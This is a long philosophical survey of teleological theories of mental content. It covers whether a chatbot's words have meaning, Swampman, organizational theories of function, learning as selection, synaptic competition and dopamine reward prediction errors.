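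Millikan's account suggests a different answer about the chatbot's word "bat". She points out that raising a hand can be a vote or a request to speak, depending on which earlier hand-raisings it was copied from. If English speakers had always called the animal a "flittermouse" and kept "bat" for the sports equipment, a model trained on their text would presumably have answered that a flittermouse is a mammal. If they had renamed the sports equipment instead, the answer would have stayed the same. The word in the actual answer is therefore a copy of people's uses of "bat" for the animal, whether or not the model has any intentions.

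Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that copying preserves meaning only when it also preserves somebody's intention, as photocopying a book does. They add that training would have produced the same model if people had used the same sentences with wildly different meanings, so the model isn't sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier would also have produced the same copy whatever the sentences meant, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their better reply is that a language model, unlike a photocopier, combines words in new ways. Whether that matters depends on whether words and grammatical constructions can keep their meanings in new sentences without a speaker. Millikan thinks they can. On a theory closer to Lewis's, in which words get their content from thoughts, it is more natural to say that each new sentence needs a thinker to give it meaning.

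Sita's case shows that intentions affect what people say, but it doesn't show that only intentions can give words a meaning. Grindrod suggests that intentions may be one of several sources of meaning. Nina's "Wasp!" had a public meaning that didn't match her own state, so even if the chatbot's "bat" has a meaning, we could infer little from it about what, if anything, the model's internal states represent.

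The argument from intentions is strongest for words whose reference changes with the occasion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita told David a joke. He laughed uncontrollably." "He" probably refers to David, but a speaker could be pointing at someone else. Grindrod accepts that explaining such words will take much more work, since a language model can't point and often has no surroundings to rely on. The rest of the text may make clear who "he" is, but if it doesn't, we can't work it out from the history of the word.

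## Functions without a selection history: self-maintenance theories, 1987–2018

Most of the theories described so far trace content to the past, whether the evolution of a species, an animal's rewards or the earlier uses of a word. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no past. Lightning destroys Davidson as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This *Swampman* goes home to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and carries on writing his articles. Davidson denied that it had any thoughts. He argued that it could not recognise his friends because it had never met them.

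Many philosophers find this very hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who favour naturalistic theories, and Swampman was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains why theories based on history deny Swampman content. Suppose a blood clot gives a man a heart attack, and at that moment a chance duplicate of him appears, clutching its chest. On these theories, the man's heart is failing because it isn't doing what hearts were selected to do. The duplicate's heart has no history of selection, so it isn't supposed to do anything and can't be failing. Likewise, if the duplicate's visual system has no function, none of its visual states can be wrong, and a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything.

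Papineau's definition of function would let Swampman acquire contents later, by learning. Lalor says that Millikan and Neander rule this out, because they think learning has to start from perceptual abilities that get their content from evolution. On their view, Swampman could live for forty years and bring up children without ever having a thought, which is much harder to accept than his having no thoughts in his first second.

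### Should intuition decide?

Millikan and Papineau reply that they are trying to discover what representation is in the actual world, so an intuition about an imaginary creature can't refute their theories. Millikan adds that human beings form a historical kind, united by common descent, so what we know about people could be true of Swampman only by accident.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that some of what we know about people also applies to Swampman. If Swampman walked off a cliff, he would fall just as a person would, and the similarity would be no accident, because falling depends on his present physical make-up. Millikan therefore needs to explain why having content depends on ancestry when falling doesn't.

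Papineau compares content to water. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, so a different liquid that looked and tasted the same would not be water, whatever people felt about it. He thinks investigation has similarly shown that a history of selection unifies our everyday notion of content. He concedes that we could explain behaviour by present properties that people share with Swampman, but says we would gain nothing, since there are no swamp creatures. Shea thinks Papineau concedes too much. If both kinds of explanation were equally good, the absence of swamp creatures would not favour either, so Papineau needs to show that the historical kind explains more.

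Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with the example of a car. A whirlwind assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota Tercel from scrap. The needle on its fuel gauge moves with the petrol level, but Dretske expected us to agree that it doesn't represent that level, since nothing gave it that function. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* supports this verdict but grants Swampman "pragmatic" content. His brain matches the layout of Davidson's house as well as Davidson's brain did, and we can predict what he will do by treating that match as knowledge. The two differ in what counts as a mistake. Davidson was mistaken if he took an elm for a beech, because beeches had shaped the state he was using, but if one of Swampman's states fits elms and beeches equally well, nothing settles which trees he is wrong about.

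Shea's answer concerns simple systems, such as the one that guides a reaching hand, and leaves open whether Swampman has conscious thoughts from the start. Suppose lightning has just created two monkeys. One reaches for any grape it sees and gets it, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. Shea argues that at first nothing makes one of them right and the other wrong, since each does what it is disposed to do. But after a while the first monkey has eaten some grapes, which has helped keep it alive and preserve its way of reaching. If an injury now spoils its aim, it is making errors. A swamp creature therefore acquires contents bit by bit as it survives and learns. Shea can say this because, in his theory, task functions can come from an individual's survival as well as from learning and evolution.

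Lalor thought that even a single act might be enough to give a state content. Swampman waves at a fly and keeps waving because the fly is still there. Lalor held that by then the states guiding his hand are about the fly, because contact with it ties Swampman to one environment. If Swampman had instead been moved between planets, each with its own fly-like creatures, too quickly to finish looking at any of them, his states would have been about none of them. This reasonably explains why his states concern flies rather than some alien insect, but it is less clear how one wave could establish what would count as a mistake.

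Shea's claim that neither monkey is wrong at first is also open to doubt. The second monkey will starve if it carries on, and one might think this alone makes its reaching a failure. Organizational theories of function are attempts to develop this idea.

### Flames and hearts

On an organizational theory, a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the system that the part itself depends on. In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard (2002) objected that selected-effects theorists explain how parts came to be in organisms but treat the organization of the whole organism as a side issue. Christensen and Bickhard also called selected-effect functions "epiphenomenal", meaning that whether your heart has a function doesn't depend on anything your heart does.

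The most detailed version comes from Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. One of their examples is a candle flame, which keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises the wax, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. The flame is a *self-maintaining* system because it helps to maintain the conditions it needs to exist. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence *closure*. They think it provides a standard of success without a designer or any ancestors, because the flame goes out if it stops doing these things.

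Nobody thinks that the parts of a flame have functions, though. Mossio and colleagues explain this by the fact that all the chemicals in a flame contribute to a single pattern, so we can't distinguish what each contributes to keeping it going. Functions also require *differentiation*, which means that the system itself produces distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways. A living cell makes a membrane, which keeps the right concentrations of chemicals inside, and DNA, which serves as a template for replacing proteins as they decay. On this account, a type of trait has a function if and only if:

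1. It contributes to maintaining the organization of a system.
2. That organization produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system is differentiated.

A heart meets all three conditions. By pumping blood, it supplies cells with nutrients, removes their waste and helps keep the body's temperature steady. The body in turn builds and maintains the heart, along with other organs that do different jobs. Oxygen is useful to the body but has no function, since the body doesn't produce it. Because the definition doesn't mention ancestors, Swampman's heart would seem to have the function of pumping blood as soon as it starts beating.

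The theory also counts some surprising effects as functions. Mossio and colleagues accept that making noise could be a "secondary" function of the heart if doctors use the noise in diagnosis and so help keep the patient, and the heart, alive. Holding up glasses could be a secondary function of the nose. They call pumping blood and warming air "primary" functions because the heart and the nose would still do these things in a simpler organization, without doctors or opticians. They expect primary functions to coincide with selected-effect functions in many cases.

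### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

A heart has a function but doesn't represent anything, so an organizational theory of content needs a further step, which Mark Bickhard had already proposed. His *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993) began by attacking the idea that a state represents whatever it corresponds to. Three dots in Morse code stand for the letter S, but only for people who already know the letter S. One code can borrow its content from another, but something must have content that isn't borrowed. Bickhard argued that a correspondence between a frog's nerve cells and flies can't be the source of that content, because only an outside observer can see both the cells and the flies.

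This is a good objection to the view that correspondence is enough. It has less force against Dretske or Millikan, who add a function to the correspondence and don't think the frog needs to know about either. But Bickhard wanted content to make a difference to the animal itself, and he looked for that content in what the animal is ready to do next.

Bickhard's simplest example is a bacterium that swims straight ahead while the concentration of sugar is rising, and tumbles and sets off in a new direction when it falls. Unlike a candle, which can't do anything about running out of wax, the bacterium changes what it does when its circumstances change. Swimming ahead helps to keep the bacterium alive only if there is food in that direction. According to Bickhard, the state that keeps it swimming therefore presupposes that there is. If an experimenter replaces the sugar with a chemical that affects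 the bacterium's receptors in the same way but has no food value, the bacterium still swims ahead. What its state presupposes is then false, so in a primitive sense the bacterium has misrepresented its surroundings.

The bacterium has no way to register this mistake. Animals with more complex nervous systems can do several things in the same situation and need some way to select one. A frog might be able to catch a fly on its left or a worm on its right. Bickhard thinks the frog's internal states indicate which interactions are available and how they would turn out. He calls these indications *anticipations*, though they need not be conscious. If the frog flicks its tongue and the indicated result doesn't follow, the anticipation was false, and the mismatch can change what the frog does next. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard 2009) describes representation as emerging in this way from a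 particular kind of function.

On Bickhard's view, when the pigeon that learned to peck a red, round key for grain sees the key, the state it triggers indicates that pecking will bring grain, so the state is wrong when the hopper is empty. Millikan's theory gives the same result. But for Bickhard, the 100 rewarded trials only explain how the state came about. If a surgeon had made the same connections, the state would have had the same content. Learned content would therefore be the same in kind as evolved content, and novel contents would need no special explanation. For example, a driver's response to a red light can indicate what will happen if the car doesn't stop, even though traffic lights played no part in human evolution.

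This doesn't settle what the pigeon's state represents. As on Millikan's theory, the content could end up including everything that successful pecking depends on, even the absence of hawks. Shea also notes that an animal may represent everything correctly and still fail because something goes wrong when it acts. A pigeon that slips and misses the key, for example, may still have been right about the grain.

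It is also unclear what counts as success, because what an animal anticipates may not be what keeps it alive. Shea mentions rats that learn to press a lever that electrically stimulates the reward centres of their brains. A rat that presses the lever gets the result its state indicates, so the state is correct if success means getting what the animal anticipates. But the stimulation does nothing to keep the rat alive, so it is hard to see what function the state could have on a self-maintenance theory. Dretske and Papineau do not have this difficulty, because on their theories the reward itself can supply the function.

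The second swamp monkey raises the same problem. If lightning happened to leave it anticipating the taste of grape, its first reach to the right is already an error, even though it has no history. But lightning could equally have left it anticipating the feel of an empty hand, and then all its anticipations would come true while it starved.

### Too many functions and too little failure

Garson objected in 2017 and 2019 that organizational theories attribute functions to too many systems, because many simple systems that don't seem to be alive also show closure. Mossio and colleagues had excluded flames and hurricanes by requiring differentiation. Later versions of the theory also require the parts to be *constraints*, which control a flow of matter or energy. This seems to exclude the water cycle, since rain turns into rivers rather than controlling them. Philosophers still disagree about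 whether it excludes every problem case. Some sympathisers reply, much as Papineau does about Swampman, that the theory was never meant as a definition to test against our intuitions about what is alive.

A related worry is that the theory gives organisms too many functions. Shea argues that theories based on future benefits generally have this problem, because almost any effect would be helpful in some circumstances. We could count only the circumstances that the organism's ancestors faced, but that would bring evolutionary history back in. Mossio and colleagues accept that functions depend on context, but say they are not arbitrary once we specify the context. That seems true, but selected-effects theorists don't leave the choice of context to us.

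Malfunction is harder to explain. A heart in cardiac arrest contributes nothing to the body, so it seems to fail the first condition and have no function. Mossio and colleagues reply that functions belong to types of trait in classes of system. Human beings are a class whose members can't live without a pumping heart, so by that standard a stopped heart is dysfunctional. Eyes are different, because a person who goes blind can survive by finding other ways of getting about. Mossio and colleagues say that such a person has shifted to a new "regime" of self-maintenance, which leaves it unclear whether the eyes are still malfunctioning or seeing is no longer their function. They do say that a trait that has stopped doing what it was selected for, and is now useless, once had a function but no longer has one.

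This is a stronger objection to the theory of function than to the theory of content. The bacterium that swims towards the useless chemical is working properly. Its state is wrong because of the chemical, so we can explain the error without appealing to a malfunction.

### Sperm and the return of history

If functions are contributions to self-maintenance, sperm seems to have no function, because it does nothing to keep alive the animal that produces it. Reproduction can even reduce an animal's chances of survival. Shea describes an example from the philosopher of biology Paul Griffiths, in which the males of several small Australian marsupials put so much effort into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying.

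Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, tried to solve this problem by treating parents and offspring together as an "encompassing system" that maintains itself for longer than any one animal lives. Sperm helps to maintain this system, and the system produces more sperm.

Artiga and Martínez (2016), in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that this solution turns the theory into the kind it was meant to replace, an etiological theory, which explains functions by causal history. The semen of a donkey alive today exists because the semen of earlier donkeys helped them to reproduce, and a selected-effects theorist would cite the same fact. This semen also doesn't help to bring about its own existence. It can only help to produce a foal, which will later make semen of its own. To say that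 semen maintains itself, we would have to count the semen of every generation as the same thing, which Artiga and Martínez call "outlandish".

Artiga and Martínez then extend the argument to other organs. Hearts have also kept the line of donkeys going, and the line has gone on producing hearts. They see no principled reason to explain the function of semen by the whole line and the function of hearts by the individual animal, so they conclude that hearts get their functions from history too. They think malfunction also supports this conclusion, because the organizational theory can allow for failure only if a part can keep its function when it isn't contributing. If they are right, organizational functions are as "epiphenomenal" as selected-effect functions. They don't think this is a serious fault in either theory, since a device can obviously fail to do what it is for. But it removes one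 of the main reasons for preferring the organizational theory.

Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that Artiga and Martínez have misunderstood closure. The heart keeps the lungs going, the lungs then keep the heart going, and so on, but no effect travels back to the earlier heart. We can say that heart and lungs depend on each other only if we treat the earlier and later heart as the same and ignore the order of events. Closure is therefore a pattern of dependence that we describe without reference to time. We may have to watch for a while to discover the pattern, but a part's function doesn't depend on its past performance. Even something that happened only once in the history of life could be a function. Mossio and Saborido accept that, for the purpose of assigning functions, the semen of different generations counts as the same trait.

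This reply is fairly convincing for hearts, since the heart that pumped a second ago is the one pumping now. It is less convincing for semen, because a father's semen and his son's are the same only in the sense the theory requires. Mossio and Saborido also say that the theory is compatible with explaining a trait by its past effects, its future effects, or even effects it would have. The theory therefore need not be historical, since a swamp donkey's semen could have a function before any foal was born. But this also revives the worry that the theory is too liberal, because we now have to say in which circumstances the semen would have these effects.

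One could instead accept two kinds of function, one for maintaining the individual and another for reproducing it, as the philosopher Craig Delancey suggested in 2006, but this gives up a unified theory. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes another proposal, published by Maley and Piccinini in 2017, in which a function is a regular contribution by a type of trait to an organism's goals, which include reproduction as well as survival. Sperm then has a function without any encompassing system. A stopped heart could also keep its function, because hearts in general regularly pump blood. Swampman's heart would have the same function as ours if resemblance is enough to put them in the same type, but not if types depend on descent, which returns us to Millikan's reply.

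## Is learning a form of selection? The dispute of 1997–2010

Papineau's explanation of novel contents works only if learning is a form of selection. Thorndike and Skinner had compared learning to natural selection, but only in words, and it was hard to tell how far the comparison held. In 1997 two economists showed that the same mathematics describes natural selection and one simple kind of learning.

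### Cross's rule

The economist John Cross had published the learning rule in 1973. The learner can perform several acts, each with some probability *p*. An act brings a reward *r* between 0 and 1, and a fixed number *a* sets how strongly rewards change the probabilities. When an act is rewarded, its probability rises by *a* · *r* · (1 − *p*). The probability of every other act falls by *a* · *r* times its present value, so the total stays at 1. An act that brings no reward changes nothing.

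For example, a pigeon might either peck a key or scratch the floor, each with a probability of 0.5. Pecking brings a reward of 1, scratching brings 0, and *a* is 0.1. If the pigeon pecks, the probability of pecking rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, to 0.55. If it scratches, the probabilities don't change. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected increase in the probability of pecking is 0.025.

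Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, derive the general formula. An act gains when the learner performs it and gets a reward, and loses when some other act brings a reward. Weighting these gains and losses by how likely each act is gives an expected change of

*a* · *p* · (*r* − average reward)

where the average covers all the acts, weighted by their probabilities. For the pigeon the average is 0.5, and 0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) is again 0.025.

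Evolutionary theorists already had this formula. Their *replicator equation* describes a large population of several types. Each type's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the difference between the type's fitness and the average fitness. If half of a population are peckers with a fitness of 1 and half are scratchers with a fitness of 0, the peckers' share grows at a rate of 0.25, or by about 0.025 in a tenth of a unit of time. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that Cross's kind of learning approaches the replicator equation as the learner's steps get smaller. When Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of learners playing simple games, with *a* set at 0.001, the learners' paths followed the equation precisely.

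The steps have to be small because a single pigeon never changes by the expected amount. After its first act, the probability of pecking is either 0.5 or 0.55, never the expected 0.525. Over many tiny steps, these chance differences average out. If *a* were 1, a single full reward would raise an act's probability to 1, and the pigeon would never try anything else. In an earlier version of their paper, Börgers and Sarin say that even with small steps, their learning model matches the replicator equation only under certain conditions. Otherwise there is a second effect, probability matching, which is the tendency to choose an option about as often as it is rewarded rather than always choosing the best one.

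### Genes, antibodies and pecks

Börgers and Sarin wanted an interpretation of evolutionary game theory that did not depend on biology, and they were not writing about mental content. Whether their result helps Papineau depends on what selection is. In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) proposed a definition meant to cover biology, immunology and behaviour. They defined selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some variants to leave more copies than others.

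Antibodies fit this definition well. The body makes many cells that carry slightly different antibodies. When a virus arrives, the cells whose antibodies happen to stick to it divide much more than the rest, and their daughter cells make the same antibody or a slightly altered one. This all happens inside one body, so selection does not require generations of organisms. The copies are also easy to identify, since one cell divides into two.

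In operant conditioning, variation and interaction with the environment are easy to find, but replication is harder. The pigeon pecks, scratches and wanders about, and only pecking brings grain. Its repeated pecking is supposed to be the replication, but Monday's peck ends long before Tuesday's begins, and it isn't clear in what sense the second is a copy of the first. Cross's rule doesn't help, because it deals only with probabilities.

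According to a looser definition in *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, there is selection whenever some variants recur more than others, and copying is only one way for them to recur. Operant conditioning easily meets this definition. However, Papineau needs a definition that picks out the processes that give things functions, and a looser one may include processes that don't.

### Rocks on a beach

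Kingsbury pressed this worry in *Learning and Selection* (2008), using the example of a beach where some rocks are harder than others. The waves grind the soft rocks into sand first, so after a while most of the rocks left are hard. The environment has favoured hardness, but nobody would say that a rock's hardness is *for* withstanding waves. Kingsbury calls this sorting rather than selection, because the rocks don't reproduce. If rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, and hard rocks had more offspring because they lasted longer, then today's rocks would be hard because hardness had helped their ancestors, and their hardness would have a function.

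The example shows that outlasting its neighbours isn't always enough to give something a function, but it doesn't show that copying makes the difference. Garson and Papineau later denied that functions require copying.

Much the same equation also describes the rocks and the pigeon. Suppose half the rocks are hard and half are soft, and a century of waves destroys half of the soft ones and none of the hard ones. The survival rates are 1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.75. The hard rocks' share therefore grows by 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.17, which takes it from a half to two thirds. This is the replicator formula with survival in place of fitness, except for the division by 0.75, which accounts for the fall in the total number of rocks. So if the rocks' hardness has no function, fitting the formula can't be enough to give the pigeon's pecking a function.

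This sort of formula describes many processes. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, which divides any change in an average into changes in how common the variants are and changes in the variants themselves. From this he derives a general form that covers natural selection, the updating of probabilities on new evidence, gradient descent, and Newton's method for finding a function's maximum or minimum. Frank stresses that the result is a way of writing down change, not an empirical hypothesis. It would be odd to conclude from it that Newton's method is a kind of natural selection.

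The replicator equation can also describe different processes, so it doesn't show which one is at work. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three processes that lead to it. In one, organisms reproduce at rates that depend on their fitness. In another, individuals occasionally look at someone else's choice and may imitate it if it does better than their own. In the third, players keep a running score for each option and favour those with higher scores, without copying anyone. All three follow the replicator equation when the steps are tiny, but they can behave differently when the steps are large, even in a simple game with two options that get worse as more players choose them. The reproducing population always settles down. The imitators may settle down or fluctuate chaotically, depending on the details of the game, and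 the score-keepers almost always end in chaos once their steps are large enough.

The 1997 result still helps Papineau somewhat. When the learning steps are small, an act becomes more frequent in proportion to how much better than average it does, so its past effects explain why the animal now performs it so often. This is the kind of explanation selected-effects theorists want. But the equation doesn't show whether anything is copied, and it applies only to learning from reward.

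### The tomato grower

Anyone who says that learning is selection must therefore say what gets copied. According to Kingsbury, a copy must share some properties with the original, the original must have caused it to exist, and it would have lacked some of the shared properties if the original had lacked them. These conditions are deliberately generous. This week's food meets all three, because last week's food gave you the energy to find it, but it isn't a copy of last week's food. Kingsbury accepts that operant conditioning may well be selection by this standard, then asks whether human beliefs come about in a similar way.

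Papineau's only example was the child whose parents encourage it to say "blue" at blue things. Kingsbury objects that infants can distinguish colours at four months, before anyone can praise them for getting a colour right. So the encouragement can't give the child the belief that something is blue. At most it could teach the child the word for that colour. But Chomsky had discredited this account of word learning in a 1959 review of Skinner's work, and children learn plenty of words without such encouragement, as long as people talk to them.

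Kingsbury then tries to construct a better example for Papineau, in which a grower works out over five years how to grow good tomatoes. The grower first tries two varieties in untreated soil, and drops the second because it does worse. The first still doesn't do well enough, so the grower tries changing the soil's acidity. The plants do worse in less acid soil and better in more acid soil, so the grower adds nutrients to the acid soil as well. The tomatoes thrive, and after several good seasons the grower believes that this is the way to grow good tomatoes.

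The grower's hypotheses do form a sort of family tree, in which the better ones have modified descendants and the others die out. But the winning hypothesis has no descendants, because the grower stops modifying it once it works. From then on it only survives, as the hard rocks do.

The things that multiply might be the plantings, or the occasions on which the grower recalls the hypothesis, since each spring's planting resembles the one before. But the same lasting belief produces both plantings, so one is no more the parent of the other than one red blood cell is the parent of another from the same bone marrow. Kingsbury replies on Papineau's behalf that a mother's heart doesn't directly produce her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with functions. Kingsbury therefore allows that trial and error may sometimes be selection, but only in very carefully arranged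 examples.

That may concede too much. The genes that build hearts are copied, so a mother and her child each have their own. The grower has a single belief that lasts from one spring to the next, and it is hard to find any copying there, even at a lower level.

### Reading that Paris is the capital of France

People get many of their beliefs from what others say or write. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France will remember this and forget the typeface and the position of the sentence on the page. This is a kind of filtering, but the reader has not tried out "Paris is the capital of Spain" and found that it worked less well. The reader also usually gets no immediate benefit, whereas the pigeon gets its grain at once. Kingsbury considers whether people might simply find it satisfying to acquire well-supported beliefs. Even if they do, a reader who has never thought about the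 matter has no rival beliefs, so the satisfaction cannot reinforce one over another.

Defenders of the selection view could fall back on the claim that selection acts on concepts, and that beliefs get their functions from the concepts in them. Some cognitive scientists, including Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, describe concept learning as selective. On their view, the brain starts with a large stock of specific structures, and experience determines which become fixed. Kingsbury replies that here too some items last and others disappear, but none multiply.

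It is also unclear what would reward a concept. A concept is useful only as part of beliefs and desires that affect what someone does, and infants acquire concepts before they can do much. Kingsbury doesn't think this objection is decisive. Infants interact with people in subtle ways that may benefit them, and they may enjoy making finer distinctions for its own sake, though Kingsbury knew of no research on whether they do.

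Kingsbury argues that even if concepts have functions, beliefs would not inherit functions from them. Kingsbury's example is a can-opener, whose handle has the function of turning a cog, which turns the blade that cuts the lid. If these parts had come from other devices and fallen together by accident, the result would open cans, but that would not be its function. A complex thing doesn't get a function merely because its parts have functions. So the belief that snow is white may have no function, even if the concepts of snow and whiteness do.

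This seems right about functions, but meanings, unlike functions, do combine in this way. Kingsbury accepts that a belief without a function of its own might still get its content from its concepts. That would preserve a version of teleosemantics, though not quite Papineau's, since he explained a belief's truth condition by the purpose of the whole belief. The other option Kingsbury leaves open is to adopt Millikan's derived functions.

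### Eric the rat

Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, defends a narrower claim than Papineau's. He agrees with Kingsbury that children don't acquire language or concepts by selection, and he sets aside knowledge and representation to focus on new skills. But he thinks operant conditioning satisfies Hull and colleagues' definition of selection. The animal's behaviour varies, the animal repeats some acts, and rewards determine which it repeats most.

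Artiga's main concern is an objection that Price made in 2001. If a history of reward and punishment sets its own standard of success, it is hard to see how an animal could ever learn the wrong thing. For example, a mouse named Natasha eats some blackberries just after acid rain has fallen on them. They make her ill, and from then on she avoids blackberries, the most nutritious fruit in her diet. Another mouse, Frederick, learns in the same way to avoid a plant that really is poisonous. Since both mice went through the same learning process, something other than that process must explain why only Natasha made a mistake.

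Artiga agrees that the function comes from evolution in this case. Mice have evolved to follow a rule, roughly that they should not eat anything that smells like food that made them ill, and the rule has the further function of keeping them away from poison. Natasha followed the rule without achieving its purpose, so her case doesn't require a function acquired by learning. Her case is also a doubtful example of selection, since a single bad meal is usually enough to produce such an aversion, and Hull and colleagues require repeated cycles for a process to count as selection.

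Artiga's other animal is Eric, a rat in a box with a light and a lever. Pressing the lever brings food when the light is on, and after some accidental successes Eric learns to press it then. No evolved rule can be specific to levers or lights, which played no part in the evolution of rats, and many other rewards would have worked as well as food. The most specific rule evolution could have given Eric is something like "do whatever gets reinforced". In Artiga's view, following that rule is acquiring a new function. Eric's own history of reward makes pressing the lever, rather than turning somersaults, what he is supposed to do. He could still have learned the wrong thing, because the learning mechanism has the evolved function of increasing the animal's fitness, and not every rewarded habit does that.

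If Artiga is right, Millikan's and Papineau's accounts can both be true of Eric, because evolution gave his learning a very general function, which it carries out through a second process of selection. This combination is attractive, but it applies to the habits of rats and pigeons, whereas Papineau had wanted to explain human beliefs. It also doesn't fully explain what gets copied. Artiga treats talk of behaviour and talk of neural connections as two ways of describing one process. But a later lever press might count as a copy of an earlier one, while a connection in Eric's brain stays in place and gets stronger. On most teleological theories, the brain state has the content, and Garson and Papineau thought it a stretch to say that synapses make copies of themselves.

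## Selection among synapses, 2012–2019

A synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another, can grow, weaken or disappear, but it doesn't reproduce. If learning could create functions only by copying something, it could create few in the brain. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, therefore dropped the requirement of copying and defined a trait's function as whatever it did in the past that contributed to its differential reproduction, or to its differential retention, within a population. Differential retention, or *differential persistence*, only requires that some members of the population outlast others because of what they do.

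Garson (2016) argued for this *generalized selected effects theory* a few years later, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*. He pointed out that philosophers usually accept the traditional theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait exists, and allows a trait to fail to perform its function. A theory based on differential persistence does all of this too. If a synapse survived because it carried visual signals, then carrying them explains why the synapse is there, and it may later fail to carry them. Garson concluded that anyone who accepts the traditional theory for these reasons has no grounds for requiring copying. He conceded that the argument doesn't apply to someone who accepts that theory for a different reason, such as its fit with the way evolutionary biologists use the word "function".

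### Kittens with one eye covered

Garson's main example of competition between synapses comes from experiments that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in the 1960s. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for the first few months of life, and by the end the vast majority of these cells responded only to the open eye. The covered eye must have lost its connections because the open eye was active, and not just from disuse, since kittens that grew up in the dark, using neither eye, largely kept the normal proportion of cells that respond to both.

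The synapses may be competing for a substance that the target neuron makes and that they need to survive. Extra amounts of this substance prevent the cortex from dividing into separate territories for each eye, and a shortage makes the connections from both eyes decay. On Garson's theory, the surviving synapses acquire the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain because doing so let them outcompete other synapses.

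Neurons can also strengthen a connection simply because they are often active together, without any rival losing out. Garson calls this *neural construction* and thinks that it can amplify existing functions but not create new ones. He needs the distinction because almost every synapse that is often active grows stronger, and if that were enough for a function, a circuit that produces epileptic seizures might have the function of producing them. Selection requires that one synapse persist *rather than* another whose chances of persisting it affects. If neuron A's connection to C grows stronger while B's connection to D weakens, and neither change influences the other, there has been no selection, even if all four neurons are neighbours. Selection and construction both happen in the brain, but Garson admits that nobody knows which is more common, or therefore how many functions the brain acquires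 through selection.

### A rat with two synapses

Garson and Papineau used this theory to explain how a brain could acquire a new representation. They imagined a rat that lives where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron in its brain responds to red things and another to blue things, and both have synapses on a third neuron that triggers eating. The rat gets food when it tries a red thing but not when it tries a blue thing, so the first neuron's synapse survives and the second's disappears.

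The surviving synapse outlasted its rival by causing the rat to eat when something red was in front of it, so doing that is its function. The vehicle of the representation is the synapse's activity, the release of a chemical signal from one cell to the next. On a consumer-based theory like Millikan's, this activity represents something edible, because the rat's eating succeeds only if something edible is there.

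In real brains, such a decision rarely depends on just two synapses. Garson and Papineau say that the same account works for a long pathway, or for a group of synapses that survives by outcompeting another group. The vehicle can also be more specific. If one synapse outlasted another because its neuron fired faster, the vehicle is a burst of firing at that rate.

Garson and Papineau do not think that learned content differs in kind from evolved content. They say that the frog's inherited wiring represents prey "in an entirely analogous way", although the selection took place among its ancestors. Learning may even help a circuit become inherited. A complex circuit may need several genes, which will rarely occur together by chance. But if animals can already learn the whole circuit, any one of these genes is useful by itself because it makes the rest easier to learn. Later generations can then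 gradually come to inherit what earlier ones had to learn. It would be odd if the circuit's content changed in kind during this process, though Dretske could reply that the change is in whether the content explains the individual's behaviour.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

In the rat example, something has to link the arrival of food to the synapse that led to it. Garson and Papineau suggest that dopamine does this. It is a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release over a wide area.

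*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a reward such as fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the reward. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the reward. If the monkey made a mistake and got no reward, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate just when the reward was due, more than a second after the light.

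The neurons were therefore not simply registering rewards. Schultz and colleagues proposed that they signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. They calculated it with a formula from machine learning:

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ · *V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, and *V*(*t*) is the animal's prediction, at that time, of all the reward still to come in the trial. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

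Suppose that γ is 1, the juice is worth 1, and a half-trained monkey predicts 0.6 just before the juice arrives and 0 afterwards. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The model then adds the error times a learning rate to the weight of each cue that was active. If the rate is 0.1, the light's weight rises by 0.04, and the next prediction is 0.64. Once the prediction reaches 1, the juice produces no error. If the juice then fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1 and produces an error of 1. These errors match the recordings, which showed a burst of firing at the light, no response to the predicted juice and a drop in firing when the juice failed to come.

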